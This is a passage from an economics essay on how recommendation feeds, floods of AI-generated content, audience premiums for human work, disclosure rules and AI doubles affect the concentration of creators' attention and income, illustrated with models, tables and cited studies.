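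After a million steps, the hundredth person to join has about 396 views if γ is 0.2, but only 99 if γ is 0.5. The creators with more views than her are those who joined before her, a fraction j/t of the total. For large x, this fraction falls in proportion to x^(−1/(1 − γ)). The exponent for the density is one higher, so

α = 1 + 1/(1 − γ)

The formula for top shares also becomes simpler. Its exponent, 1 − 1/a, equals γ, so the top fraction p of creators receives a share p^γ of the attention.

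| Exploration share γ | α | Attention going to the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | Nearly all |
| 0.2 | 2.25 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 10% |

The first row is a limit, because a newcomer with no views could never get any if γ were exactly 0. The shares apply to creators within the power-law range, and they would be higher if the count included the many newcomers with almost no views.

γ describes the net effect of viewers' choices and a platform's own rules, which may include boosting new posts and limiting repetition. Strauss and colleagues warn against reading it as a setting inside any real platform. A value of α near 2 means the whole system behaves as if it explored very little, even if some parts explore a lot.

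### What the model cannot explain

α cannot fall below 2 in this model, yet the estimate for Patreon creators whose fans come from YouTube is about 1.8. To get 1.8, 1/(1 − γ) would have to be 0.8, which makes γ −0.25. Instagram's estimate of 1.84 needs a γ of about −0.19. A probability can't be negative, so preferential attachment with some random exploration cannot produce earnings this unequal. Something else must add to the inequality.

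One possible explanation for the difference between the estimates and the model is that large creators turn a larger share of their viewers into subscribers, since the estimates measure earnings and the model describes attention. Even if the platform explored almost nothing, so that attention had an α of 2, a creator with ten times the audience would have to earn about 1.8 times as much per viewer to bring α for earnings down to 1.8. If γ were 0.2, she would have to earn about 3.7 times as much per viewer. Strauss and colleagues have no viewing data to test whether large creators earn that much more.

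Attention could also grow more than proportionally with popularity. A feed that puts the same ten most popular posts at the top for everyone gives the eleventh nothing, even if it is almost as popular as the tenth. Creators also differ in appeal, as in Rosen's theory, while in the model they differ only in luck and when they joined. Part of the gap may be statistical, because real earnings at the very top fall below the fitted line.

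The model also gives far too much weight to starting early. With γ at 0.2, someone who joins when the platform has reached 90% of its present size gets practically nothing. But Instagram reports that the home-cooking account @pov_husband went from no followers in April 2024 to more than two million in less than a year. Instagram chose this case to advertise its system, so it shows that such growth is possible but not how often it happens.

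The model is more useful for predicting the direction of an effect than its size. Other things being equal, attention will be more concentrated on a platform that explores less.

### Evidence from short-video apps

If feeds that test each post gave everyone a fair chance, views should be more evenly spread on apps that rely on them. Chen and colleagues compared Kuaishou with Bilibili, a Chinese site for longer videos where viewers usually click on what they want to watch. They counted the first seven days of views for about 248 million Kuaishou videos and 4.7 million Bilibili videos, all uploaded in the same two weeks of 2024.

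| | Kuaishou | Bilibili |
|---|---|---|
| Videos with ten views or fewer | 36.1% | 15.9% |
| Share of views going to the top 0.1% of videos | 58.8% | 28.9% |
| Share of views going to the top 0.01% of videos | 22.7% | 6.8% |
| Gini coefficient of views per video | 0.977 | 0.959 |

Views were clearly more concentrated on Kuaishou, which relies on recommendations, than on Bilibili. But a creator's results varied more from one video to the next on Kuaishou. Creators whose typical video ranked in the lower half had a better chance of a hit (a video in the top 5%) than similar creators on Bilibili, and the advantage was largest for the least successful. Chen and colleagues conclude that Kuaishou is even fairer to creators, although a few videos get most of the views.

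The figures don't fully support that conclusion, because they don't measure how total views were divided among creators. Unknown people could have a better chance of a hit while a few stars still get most of the views over a year. Two weeks is also too short to see whether a hit leads to a following or any income. The two sites differ in size, video length and subject, and Bilibili also recommends videos, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the feed.

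Strauss and colleagues say that TikTok may promote more little-known content, but that there is no evidence on whether this has made earnings more equal.

Zhou, Li and Wang (2025), in *When Stars Are Silenced*, studied a leading Chinese social media platform that temporarily suspended some of its star creators. Engagement fell significantly for the middle tier, while the least popular creators gained exposure and other top creators saw little or no change. Preferential attachment would instead predict that the remaining creators gain the suspended stars' audience in proportion to their own size, with the middle tier gaining more views than the small creators.

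Zhou and colleagues see this as a sign of how platform algorithms move attention around. The stars may have brought people to the app, and the middle tier may have depended on viewers who came for a star and went on to watch similar but smaller accounts. With the stars gone, the feed may have shown unknown creators instead. The study does not settle this, and exposure for small creators is not the same as engagement or income. Still, the finding is a reason to doubt that limiting stars would help the middle tier.

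### A hundredfold flood

After Anthropic released its Claude Opus 5.5 model on September 22, 2026, people began asking such models to write programs that draw explainer videos frame by frame. Zou and Xu say their team used to need five days to make a five-minute science video. The team can now make three to five a day with a person checking each one, or about twenty a day, a hundred times the old rate, if the videos only have to look good.

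Testing that many videos is a problem because viewers' time does not grow with the number of uploads. A platform could show each video to fewer people, but small tests are unreliable. If half of all viewers would finish a video, a test on 100 people will usually give a completion rate between 40% and 60%, while a test on ten people could easily give anything from 20% to 80%. The platform could instead keep the tests large and use more of its viewers' time for them. But if untested videos take up 10% of viewing now, they would take up all of it with ten times as many uploads.

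When good videos are rarer, a larger share of the videos that pass the test are mediocre ones that got lucky. Suppose that 90% of good videos pass and only 10% of mediocre ones do. If 5% of uploads are good, about a third of those that pass are good. If AI uploads dilute the good ones to 0.05%, fewer than one in 200 of those that pass are good, even though the test is as accurate as before.

Zou and Xu simulated a recommendation system that tests videos in three layers, with 100, 500 and 2,500 viewers per video and a fixed total number of test views in each layer. At the start, 5% of uploads were good. Almost all videos in the top layer were good until uploads had tripled. Good videos then fell to about 12% of the top layer with ten times as many uploads, and to about 0.1% with a hundred times as many. Even when the number of good videos also grew a hundredfold, they made up only about 10%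 of the top layer. When producers designed the extra videos just to pass the test, tripling uploads reduced good videos to about 7% of the top layer.

The exact numbers depend on settings that Zou and Xu chose for illustration. When they halved and doubled each setting in turn, good videos fell below half of the top layer at between about three and forty times the original number of uploads. With three settings doubled in the platform's favour, this happened at between 50 and almost 200 times, but viewers then had to spend a fifth of their time on tests.

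It is also uncertain how close real platforms are to these levels. The number of new e-books on Amazon rose about two and a half times in three years, less than the threefold increase the simulated platform could handle. Video may be growing faster, but platforms have published no figures on code-generated videos. The hundredfold figure is what one team can do without checking quality, and an entire platform would probably grow less.

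The simulation also evaluates each video without using information about who made it. A real platform can check an account's record and use software to remove the worst material before anyone sees it. Zou and Xu accept that software can do this but doubt that it can tell a good video from an acceptable one.

Using an account's record to recommend content would protect established creators and disadvantage newcomers. Zou and Xu expect platforms to do this because a platform loses much more when a creator who attracts advertisers moves to a rival than when an unknown talent goes unnoticed.

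In the mixed model, this response affects the top share more than the flood itself does. If ten times as many accounts join and γ stays the same, each newcomer gets a tenth of the random views she would have had, but α does not change. Established creators lose much less because they grow mainly through their existing popularity. If the platform instead cuts γ from 0.2 to 0.1 to protect viewers from bad uploads, α falls from 2.25 to about 2.11, and the top 1%'s share of attention rises from 40% to 63%.

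Shapiro, a media analyst, argues in *Pareto to Creato* (2026) that people rely more on what others have chosen when they have more to choose from, so AI will make hits bigger and rarer. He estimates that about 10% of titles account for roughly 80% of consumption in corporate media, while less than 1% account for 99% in creator media. His explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't show that the amount of content caused the difference.

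### Paying for more exploration

The most direct remedy is to raise γ, and experiments from before the surge in AI-generated content suggest that platforms would lose little by doing so. According to *Fresh Content Needs More Attention* (2023), a one-month test on a platform with billions of users found that a separate recommendation channel for new posts led people to upload more and helped more posts find an audience, while time spent on the platform fell slightly.

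*PIE* (2023) found that engagement fell by 0.53% when a video platform showed people uncertain recommendations and did not use their reactions to improve the system. When the platform did use those reactions, there was no statistically significant effect on viewing or on how many users came back. *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, which describes three months of tests, found that exploration gave new and little-known videos more exposure and improved users' experience in the long run.

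The loss is a small percentage but can be a large sum. If a platform earned $50 billion a year from advertising and its revenue rose and fell in proportion to engagement, a 0.53% drop in engagement would cost it $265 million a year.

Exploration also rewards uploads regardless of who or what made them. If nine out of ten new accounts post mass-produced AI videos, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.2 gives human newcomers only 2% of attention instead of 1%. The mass producers get the other 18%, which gives them even more reason to post. More exploration will therefore help human beginners only if the platform also limits which uploads it tests.

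### Limits on mass-produced content

Platforms handle AI content very differently. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026), a study of how people think about low-quality AI content, reports that Pinterest has introduced tools to filter out AI images and that TikTok is expanding automatic labels. Facebook's vice president of product said that Facebook treats AI content the same as human work.

Some publishers and websites have restricted submissions. Amazon has limited each account on its self-publishing service to three new books a day since 2023, and the programming site Stack Overflow banned AI-written answers in December 2022, partly because its moderators could not keep up. A science fiction magazine closed submissions after receiving more than 500 machine-written stories in 20 days, according to Zou and Xu.

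A limit on volume costs little to run and does not require detecting AI, but a generous limit has little effect. Three books a day allows 1,095 a year, far more than the 200 romance novels Coral Hart reportedly produced in one year. A strict limit would push producers to open more accounts, and the platform would have to pay for identity checks.

Limits on pay are meant to reduce the motive to mass-produce posts. When AI brings the cost of production close to zero, nearly all of the payment is profit. If the platform shares out a fixed pool of money, the extra posts also lower everyone else's pay. This can happen even without AI. In 2020, TikTok launched a $200 million fund for US creators and divided it by views. One well-known creator said that his rate fell from about 5 cents to 2.5 cents per thousand views as more people joined.

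A platform could refuse to pay for mass-produced videos, or pay only accounts with an established audience. To refuse payment for mass-produced videos, the platform must be able to recognise them. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) explains that detection tools often fail on the output of unfamiliar AI models, and that a screenshot can remove the hidden labels some AI companies add. Honest creators would lose income whenever the platform mistook their videos for mass-produced ones, and the platform would have to handle their appeals. Paying only established accounts is simpler but hurts beginners, and it would probably raise the share of payouts that goes to the top earners.

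Chaimanowong's proposal does not rely on detecting AI posts. In his model, human creators bear a cost to make posts that suit their own tastes, while AI generates random posts at no cost. The AI posts do not match the range of viewers' tastes, so some subjects get too many posts and others too few. As a result, viewers engage less and the platform earns less.

The model assumes that each extra post on a subject adds less engagement than the last. With one typical setting, four times as many posts for the same viewers produce only twice as many likes, so each post gets half as many. Chaimanowong finds that sharing some of the platform's revenue with certain creators under a suitable pay scheme leads more people to make valuable work themselves and raises the platform's profit. This suggests that limiting AI content could pay for itself. But each creator in the model makes at most one post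 per period, so the model does not cover someone who uploads twenty videos a day.

### Separate sections for AI work

A platform could also put AI content in its own section or let viewers switch it off, as Pinterest's tools do. This would protect the attention that human creators receive as a group, but a star's share of that attention would stay the same unless the change brought back smaller creators who had quit.

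The main difficulty with a separate AI section is deciding what belongs in it. Most creators already use generative AI, so a rule that covered all AI use would move most of the platform into the section. Limiting the rule to fully synthetic videos would make it easy to evade. The platform would also lose some revenue if viewers don't visit the section and advertisers pay less for it. Meta has another reason to object, because one of its vice presidents expected AI accounts to exist on its platforms in the same way as human ones.

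Strict rules on AI can also attract creators. NYU Stern's *When Adding is Subtracting* (2026) describes research by Runshan Fu, Anindya Ghose and Hongxian Huang on two art platforms. Creators became less active on the platform that launched an AI image generator, as in Lin's study, but more active on the platform that banned AI art. They worried most about replacement, poor quality and copyright. These findings only cover how much artists post, and a platform that gains their work may still lose viewers and advertisers who don't mind AI.

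### Human curators

Zou and Xu propose using machines only to decide whether routine content is acceptable. Trusted people would judge original work, and the software would promote their choices. The writing site Medium has worked this way since 2023. Outside editors nominate stories, staff make the final decision, and the algorithm shows the chosen stories to more readers. WeChat, the Chinese messaging and publishing app, began a closed test of a similar system in October 2026, and Zou is one of the curators.

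An expert's careful opinion is a better guide to a video's quality than a stranger's swipe, and getting it takes none of the audience's time. But platforms must pay experts, and reviews are slower because a platform cannot hire enough people to look at everything. Curators also need time to earn trust. If a reader starts with no opinion of a curator and is satisfied with nine of her first ten recommendations, the reader's estimate that the next one will be good rises only from 50% to 83% by the method Zou and Xu use.

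Curators could find good beginners whom the tests miss. But a curator can become a star herself, and Zou and Xu do not determine whether readers would follow her for her choices or for who she is.

### Followers who can move

The last remedy would give creators more control over their audience without changing the feed. Strauss and colleagues propose that platforms use shared, open systems so that creators can take their followers with them when they leave. They think this would help creators more than new platforms would, because many creators depend on a single site and platforms competing for talent may pay mainly the stars.

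Creators who could leave a platform without losing their audience could bargain for more, like Koenig's performers in towns with competing television stations. The platform might have to give up some of its advertising revenue to keep them, so it has a strong reason not to let them take their audience elsewhere unless the law requires it.

Strauss and colleagues expect a rule that lets creators move their followers between platforms to raise the lowest creator earnings, but the benefits may go mostly to people who already have large followings. A beginner with 40 followers gains almost nothing from being able to move them, while a star can use the threat of leaving to demand better terms. Middle-tier creators with loyal audiences could also gain, provided the new platform shows their posts to the followers they bring. On an app that relies mainly on recommendations, a creator who arrives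 with 50,000 followers may still have her posts tested in the same way as everyone else's.

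## Whether audiences pay more for a real person

Recommendation systems respond to what viewers do, so they will promote AI videos if people watch them as readily as human ones. Some economists and technology executives, however, expect audiences to pay more for real people as AI content fills the market. Such a premium would help creators as a group, but it would make their incomes more unequal only if the stars' share of it exceeded their present share of creators' income.

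### The argument for a premium

In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas (2026) compares AI to the mechanization of farming. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900 and fewer than 2% do today, although Americans eat more. Machines made food cheap, people could eat only so much, and they spent their growing incomes on other things. Imas expects AI to have the same effect on anything a machine can make, moving spending to what he calls the relational sector, where the person doing the work is part of what the customer buys.

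He adds that people want things partly because others want them and can't have them. In an experiment he ran with Kristof Madarasz, participants were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product when they learned that a random group would be unable to get it. In later work with Graelin Mandel, people bid on art prints. Offering one copy instead of many raised the value of human-made prints by 44% and of AI-generated prints by 21%. The bidders seem to have felt that anyone could reproduce an AI picture, even when few copies existed.

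This only partly supports the case for creators. A free video that ten million people can watch is not exclusive. The premium on scarcity applies to what a creator cannot copy, such as a seat at a live show or a personal reply. Most of the jobs that Imas expects to last, such as nursing, teaching and therapy, also require the worker's time for each customer.

The economist Philip Trammell objects that people are hundreds of times richer than in the Dark Ages and still spend almost none of their income on human performers. The likely reason is that inventors kept creating other things to buy, and AI could speed that up. Imas replies that the relational sector is far wider than the arts. That may answer the objection to his forecast for the whole economy, but it gives little reason to expect more spending on creators, whose work is much more like performing than nursing.

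In a memo on the last day of 2025, reprinted in *What is Instagram's Adam Mosseri really saying in his year end memo* (Malik, 2026), the head of Instagram called authenticity "a scarce resource" that would increase demand for creators' work. He also called it "infinitely reproducible". Both claims can be true if AI can copy the look of a real person but cannot make the person real. Malik, a writer and investor, thinks that Instagram has given up on beating AI with more content and wants to decide for everyone what counts as real. Mosseri's forecast also suits Instagram because the company needs creators to keep posting.

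### Ratings and payments

In a label experiment, everyone sees the same work but only some are told that AI made it, so any difference in their reactions comes from the label. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026) found that people consistently rated creative writing lower when they believed an AI model had written it or even just helped a human author. Readers found such work less authentic, and several attempts to reduce the penalty failed. In a survey for *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work.

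Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, tested whether people act on such opinions. They gave 654 Americans the first part of a short story that GPT-4 had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. Half the readers believed Brown had written it, and half knew it came from ChatGPT. Readers could give up part of a 50-cent bonus, or do up to six minutes of typing, to see the ending.

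The AI label caused a modest but clear drop of 0.28 standard deviations in the story's ratings. It did not change how much money or work readers offered. Both groups offered about 18 cents on average, with a difference of 0.2 cents, and almost the same amount of work. Afterwards, 36.6% of readers said they would pay more for human writing. Among these readers, the label lowered ratings by half a standard deviation but still did not change offers of money or work.

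In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) built a small market for computer games with 1,025 participants. Some designed games by instructing an AI coding agent, while another AI designed games alone from a single prompt. Buyers tried a game and then stated the most they would pay, from their own bonus, to play it instead of a plain version. They offered 6.8 cents more for the AI's games when they did not know who had designed them and 6.0 cents more when they did, a difference that could be chance. Telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer did not help the human-designed games. Professionals did no better than the AI, although 59 of the 180 were content creators.

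The human designer in this market was an anonymous stranger. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that their results may not extend to superstar markets like music and books, or to buyers who feel they know the producer. Someone who has followed the same cook for six years is that kind of buyer. The experiments are therefore good evidence that people pay little extra for work just because a human made it, but they are only weak evidence of how much people will pay for a particular person's work.

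### Clicks

Labels seem to matter more when people decide whether to look at all. *The Impact of Realism and AI Disclosure on Virtual Influencer Effectiveness* (Wang, Jung and Bapna, 2025) reports a field experiment with more than 1.8 million consumers that used AI-generated influencers. Disclosing that the influencer was AI reduced link clicks and the number of people who watched for three seconds.

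This need not contradict the payment experiments. Abel and Johnson's readers had read half the story before they made an offer, and Conlon and Schwardmann's buyers had tried the game, so both groups could judge the work. Someone scrolling through a feed looks at a post for a second or two and may know little about it beyond the label. If so, the label hurts newcomers more than established creators, because newcomers depend on strangers stopping to look.

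Evidence from TikTok is less clear. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) found no statistically significant difference in engagement between labeled and unlabeled AI videos. But creators mostly decide for themselves whether to add the label, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

### When viewers have to guess

Most posts carry no reliable label. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed an online test in which 11,123 people looked at 50 pictures, 26 of them made by AI, and guessed which ones a human had made. The median person got 60% right. People judged their own favourite picture to be human-made 76.6% of the time, while other people judged the same pictures human-made 54.6% of the time. The gap was about as large for AI pictures as for human ones.

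Even among the people most hostile to AI art, 47% of favourite pictures were made by AI. In every group, whatever its opinion of AI art, at least a third of people chose an AI picture that they believed a human had made.

People may enjoy a picture more when they think a person made it, or they may assume a person made it because they enjoy it. The data can't separate these explanations, but both have similar consequences for creators. The goodwill that people reserve for humans goes to whatever they already like, including unlabelled AI work. It probably also goes to creators who already have fans, much as Adler's listeners conclude that the singer they know is better.

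### AI personas as rivals

AI personas compete with creators most directly for sponsorship, the largest source of creators' social media income. An experiment by Dominyka Venciute and colleagues compared AI personas with real people on audiences' attitudes to the brand, engagement and intention to buy. Cartoon-like personas did as well as people, but realistic ones did worse, according to MediaCat's *Influencer study*.

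In a field experiment, Wang and colleagues found that more lifelike personas got more engagement. The difference may arise because a lifelike persona benefits while viewers take it for a real person and suffers once they know it isn't. They also found that disclosure did the most damage to the most realistic personas, which fits this explanation.

*A Meta-Analytic Comparison of Human Influencers and Virtual Influencers* (2026) found that anime-like personas were less persuasive when people could not see how many followers they had. A new persona, like a new human creator, therefore seems to need an audience before it can persuade people. But a company can launch a hundred personas and keep the one that catches on.

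Audiences respond somewhat differently to virtual influencers than to human ones. *Real Talk, Virtual Faces* (2026) compared 69,498 YouTube comments on three virtual influencers and three similar human ones. Comments on the humans centred on one stable pattern, while comments on the virtual influencers were more varied and included a separate cluster about their artificial identity. Three pairs are too few to show how this affects income.

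The creators most at risk from AI personas are probably those whom sponsors hire for a pleasant face and a clear demonstration. A sponsor who wants a known person's opinion cannot get it from a persona. Few small creators are that well known, so personas may take more work from them than from stars.

### Three ways to share a premium

How a premium affects inequality depends on who receives it. For example, a market might have one star who earns $5,000 a week, ten middle creators who earn $500 each and a hundred small creators who earn $50 each.

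| Premium | Star | Each middle creator | Each small creator | Star's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5,000 | $500 | $50 | 33% |
| 20% for everyone | $6,000 | $600 | $60 | 33% |
| 50% from viewers who believe the creator is real | $7,250 | $650 | $55 | 38% |
| Personal contact, same hourly pay for all | $5,050 | $550 | $100 | 25% |
| Personal contact, higher pay for the better known | $5,500 | $650 | $100 | 25% |

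If audiences paid the same percentage more for every real person, the division of income among those people would not change. The premium would still matter to creators, because it would help human work compete with AI personas.

The third row assumes that 90% of the star's viewers believe she is real, compared with 60% of a middle creator's and 20% of a small creator's. Viewers more easily believe in creators with a long public record, which also makes a name valuable in MacDonald's model. The star then gets just over half of the extra money, each small creator gets only $5, and the top share rises.

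The last two rows assume that everyone spends ten hours a week on paid replies and calls. A star has no more hours than anyone else, so the extra income adds little to her earnings but doubles a small creator's. In the last row, the star earns ten times as much per hour as a small creator, yet her share of the income still falls from a third to a quarter. To keep her share at a third, she would have to earn 65 times as much per hour.

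She might manage that. If people want what others can't have, as Imas argues, an hour with someone who has millions of followers should be worth far more than an hour with someone who has 300. His experiments found a doubling, though, which is far less than 65 times. An AI copy that answered fans with the star's consent would also remove the limit on her time, if fans accepted it. Small creators do gain in the example, but $50 for ten hours is only $5 an hour.

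None of the experiments measured how a premium varies with the size of a creator's audience. Audiences could pay a premium for both trust and contact, and the two premiums would partly offset each other's effects on the share of income going to top earners.

### Signs of authenticity that AI can copy

Creators have long used rough video, unflattering pictures and personal stories to show that they are real. Mosseri called this rawness "proof" that something is real because it is imperfect, but he expected AI to copy the imperfect look fairly soon.

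Rough videos become weaker evidence that an account is real as more AI personas post them. Suppose half the accounts a viewer comes across belong to real people. If 80% of real people post rough videos and only 10% of AI personas do, seeing a rough video raises the chance that an account is real from 50% to 89%. If 80% of personas post them too, the chance stays at 50%.

Personal stories don't reliably show that a writer is human either. Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite research showing that people take first-person pronouns and mentions of family as signs of a human writer. These signs mislead readers so predictably that others can exploit them. In a study of faces, the features that people associated with real faces made AI faces look real, and the people who made the most mistakes were the most confident.

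### Other kinds of proof and what they cost

Mosseri concludes that people will have to pay more attention to who is posting than to what the post looks like. Platforms and creators can show who is posting in several ways, and the costs differ a good deal between newcomers and stars.

Labels on AI content are easy to add, but they depend on creators being honest. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* found that 58% of the AI content in one TikTok sample and 41% in another had no label, and that creators had added all but one of the existing labels. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) reports that YouTube and Spotify say disclosure does not reduce a creator's reach, so most of the penalty for disclosing comes from the audience. Labels also don't prove that unlabelled posts are real. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) cites research in which labelling some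 AI content made people more inclined to believe misleading AI content without a label.

Provenance records instead mark real material. Mosseri expects camera makers to sign each image cryptographically at capture, so that others can trace where it came from. Signing would be cheap for newcomers if ordinary phones did it, and expensive if only professional cameras did. A signed video could still show a staged scene or an actor reading an AI script.

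Live events are much harder to fake, but they have fixed costs. Suppose a room costs $1,000, tickets cost $20 and one in 200 local followers comes. A creator with 200,000 local followers sells 1,000 tickets and makes $19,000 after paying for the room. A creator with 2,000 sells ten tickets and loses $800. She could meet those ten people in a café for free, but she would not earn much from it.

Identity checks could help newcomers most. In the example above, if a check led 90% of every creator's viewers to believe she was real, the star's share would fall back from 38% to 33%. A small creator would gain $17.50 a week, while the star would gain nothing because her viewers already believed her. But a $50 fee, trivial for a star, is more than the median Patreon creator with a YouTube following earns in a month. Unless platforms pay for the checks, the people who need them most may not buy them.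 A check also shows only that a real person owns the account, not that she made the video.

An account's own history is the cheapest evidence for platforms to use. In a longer version of his text, which BetaNews quotes in *Adam Mosseri suggests highlighting ‘real media’ rather than AI content*, Mosseri wants people to see when an account was created and what else it has posted. A newcomer cannot buy five years of past posts, so this evidence favours established creators more than the other kinds do. A platform that used it for ranking would also explore less.

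### When it pays to admit using AI

Creators also have to decide what to reveal about their own use of AI. Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, model a creator with three options on a platform that requires disclosure. She can make a video by hand, use AI and hide it, or use AI and say so. Her profit in each case is

by hand: (1 − r) − c

hidden AI: (1 − r) × [β(fkv − p) + (1 − β)v] − δc

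disclosed AI: (1 − r) × fv − δc

The platform keeps a share r of the revenue. A video made by hand brings in 1 and costs c. An AI video has quality v and costs δc, where δ is a fraction. Viewers who know that AI made a video value it at a fraction f of its quality. The platform detects hidden AI use with probability β. If it does, viewers discount the video by a further factor k because the creator hid the AI use, and the platform imposes a penalty p.

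Wu and colleagues illustrate the model with r = 0.3, c = 0.5, β = 0.6 and k = 0.8. If we also assume that AI videos are as good as human ones and cost 60% as much, that the penalty is zero, and that one unit of revenue is $1,000, the three options pay as follows.

| Value viewers place on AI work they know about | By hand | Hidden AI | Disclosed AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of its quality | $200 | $148 | $50 |
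| 70% | $200 | $215 | $190 |
| 90% | $200 | $282 | $330 |

Creators whose viewers care most about human work make it by hand, and those whose viewers hardly care use AI openly. Creators between these groups are the most tempted to hide their AI use. With no penalty, disclosure beats hiding when f is above (1 − β)/(1 − kβ), which is 77% here. The threshold would drop to 36% if the platform could detect 90% of hidden AI, and rise to 83% if it detected only half. Mosseri expects detection to get worse as AI improves, so disclosure may beat hiding for fewer creators over time.

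In this example, creators stop hiding their use of AI if hiding it costs them an average of about $20 per video in penalties. Compared with relying on detection alone, the disclosure rule then raises the platform's average income per video from $280 to $288 but lowers creators' average profit from $248 to $229. Wu and colleagues prove that the rule always lowers creators' total profit. Creators who would have worked by hand anyway lose nothing, so the loss falls on those who use AI.

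The platform benefits from the rule only while AI is moderately good and moderately cheap. In the example, once AI videos are about twice as good as human ones, nobody makes videos by hand and the platform does best with no penalty.

The model has no stars, because every creator has the same costs and the same potential revenue. If revenue differs, so does the incentive to use AI. In the example, AI saves $200 per video. A creator with revenue of $1,000 per video gains from using AI openly if viewers discount the video by less than 29%, while a star with revenue of $100,000 per video gains only if they discount it by less than 0.3%. Stars therefore have good reason to keep making videos by hand unless AI improves the videos, while weak creators have good reason to use AI. If audiences value human work, those choices would widen the gap between them.

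### Hank Green and the price of being watched

In August 2026, Hank Green, one of the best-known science and education creators on YouTube, said "I appreciate the pushback" in a video answering questions about human language. AI systems often use that phrase, and fans suspected him of reading an AI script. Green denied having a script but admitted using AI in his research, as Cobb (2026) describes in *Inside the Creator AI Reckoning*. The backlash was so strong that he responded within days with a long Reddit post.

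Green's fans were reacting to AI use, which is very common among creators. *The creator economy's stance on AI is shifting* (Mercante, 2026) reports a November 2025 poll by the marketing agency Billion Dollar Boy in which 87% of creators had increased their use of AI over the previous year. YouTube requires creators to disclose realistic AI-generated video and meaningful AI alterations, but this would not normally include using AI for research. Few of the creators polled can have faced a reaction like the one Green did.

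In the disclosure model, fame raises the chance that hidden AI is detected, because thousands of attentive fans check the videos. An obscure creator who uses the same tools may never hear a complaint. Fame may also increase the loss of trust, since people who feel they know a creator can feel deceived by her. If the chance of detection is 90% and viewers who discover hidden AI discount the video by a factor of 0.3 instead of 0.8, then hiding AI in the 70% row of the table loses $98 instead of making $215.

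A penalty that grows with fame works against concentration. In the earlier example, if a scandal cut the share of the star's viewers who believe in her from 90% to 50%, her share of income would fall from 38% to 34%. But we can't tell from one case how often this happens or how much income it costs, and reporters cover such stories because the person is famous. Some of the followers a star loses may also go to another star.

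Green's case also casts doubt on the model's assumption that a human creator can clear her name at no cost if the platform wrongly flags her. He says the suspicion about the script was false, but he still had to answer it in public. He had a large audience to read his answer, whereas a newcomer who happens to talk like a chatbot may lose viewers in the first few seconds and never find out why.

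## AI doubles and the sale of a person's likeness

The mere suspicion that software had written some of Hank Green's words upset his fans. A creator with an AI double goes much further by openly letting software speak with her face and voice. If fans accept this, she can sell conversations, messages and live shows without being there, so her income no longer depends on the hours in her day. Stars have the most to gain because they have far more fans than they could serve in person.

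### The limit on a seller's time

In Rosen's model, quality usually falls as the audience grows, and for personal services it falls very fast. A creator who spends two hours a day on paid chat has 3,600 minutes a month, enough to give 1,000 customers 3.6 minutes each but 100,000 customers only about two seconds. A star therefore raises her price instead of serving everyone, and fans who can't pay it may turn to someone less famous.

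Paid messages, coaching and live selling all work this way, and people with a niche audience can earn a good income from them. Johnny Hilbrant, who parodies private equity managers as "PE Guy", earned $1 million in 12 months from brand deals, live events and Cameo, a site where people pay for personal video messages, according to IBTimes UK's *The Viral 'PE Guy' Turned Private Equity Memes* (2026). If a message took five minutes and sold for $100, 3,600 minutes a month would bring in $864,000 a year, so limited time doesn't have to mean a low income. But in the same amount of time, a creator with ten times as many fans earns more only if she can charge more.

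### What a double adds

Suppose two creators each sell 3,600 minutes of live chat a month. One has a million followers and charges $5 a minute, and the other has 10,000 followers and charges $1. The first earns $18,000 and the second earns $3,600, so the first has 100 times as many followers but only five times the income.

Now each offers a double at 20 cents a minute, and 1% of followers buy ten minutes a month. The star's double has 10,000 customers and brings in $20,000, more than she earns herself. The small creator's has 100 customers and brings in $200. Neither has lost any income, but their totals are now $38,000 and $3,800, a ratio of ten to one.

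This assumes that fans accept the double and still pay as much for the real person. The table shows what happens under other assumptions.

| | Star | Small creator | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live chat only | $18,000 | $3,600 | 5 |
| Both add doubles, live sales unchanged | $38,000 | $3,800 | 10 |
| Same, but 10% of the small creator's followers buy | $38,000 | $5,600 | 6.8 |
| Doubles halve the price of live chat for both | $29,000 | $2,000 | 14.5 |
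| Doubles halve the price of the star's live chat only | $29,000 | $3,800 | 7.6 |
| The star's double takes half the small creator's live customers | $38,000 | $2,000 | 19 |
| Only the star offers a double, fans reject it, and she loses 40% of her live sales | $10,800 | $3,600 | 3 |

The small creator does better if her followers are more interested in her double than the star's followers are in the star's double. But to keep the ratio at five, 20% of her followers would have to buy, compared with 1% of the star's.

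A small creator does worst when a star's double competes with her directly. Some of her customers may have come to her only because the star charged $5 a minute. Once they can talk to a copy of the star for 20 cents, they have less reason to pay the small creator $1, and her own double earns far too little to make up for the customers she loses. Before the star had a double, she didn't have enough time to compete for these customers.

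Doubles may also lower the price of live chat if fans see little difference between talking to a double and talking to the real person. A star can afford the lower price because her double earns more than she loses, but a small creator cannot. Still, if a creator remembers her regular customers, they may prefer talking to her rather than a copy, as in the fifth row.

The gap narrows only in the last row, where the double damages the star's reputation. Fans who know that a convincing copy exists may start to doubt that they are paying for the real person, even in live chat.

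How far the ratio moves depends on what a double earns per follower. If both creators' doubles earn k dollars per follower each month and live sales do not change, then

ratio = (18,000 + 1,000,000k) / (3,600 + 10,000k)

In the example, k is 2 cents. At 16 cents the ratio is 34, and as k rises further it approaches 100, the ratio of their followings. Incomes from personal services would then be as unequal as audiences.

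Competition could keep k low. If every creator has a double, a fan who only wants someone to chat with can choose the cheapest one, and prices fall towards the cost of running the software. At 2 cents a minute, the star's double would bring in $2,000 and the ratio would be about 5.5. She can keep her price at 20 cents only if her fans stay loyal to the creator they know, as in Adler's theory.

### Doubles on sale so far

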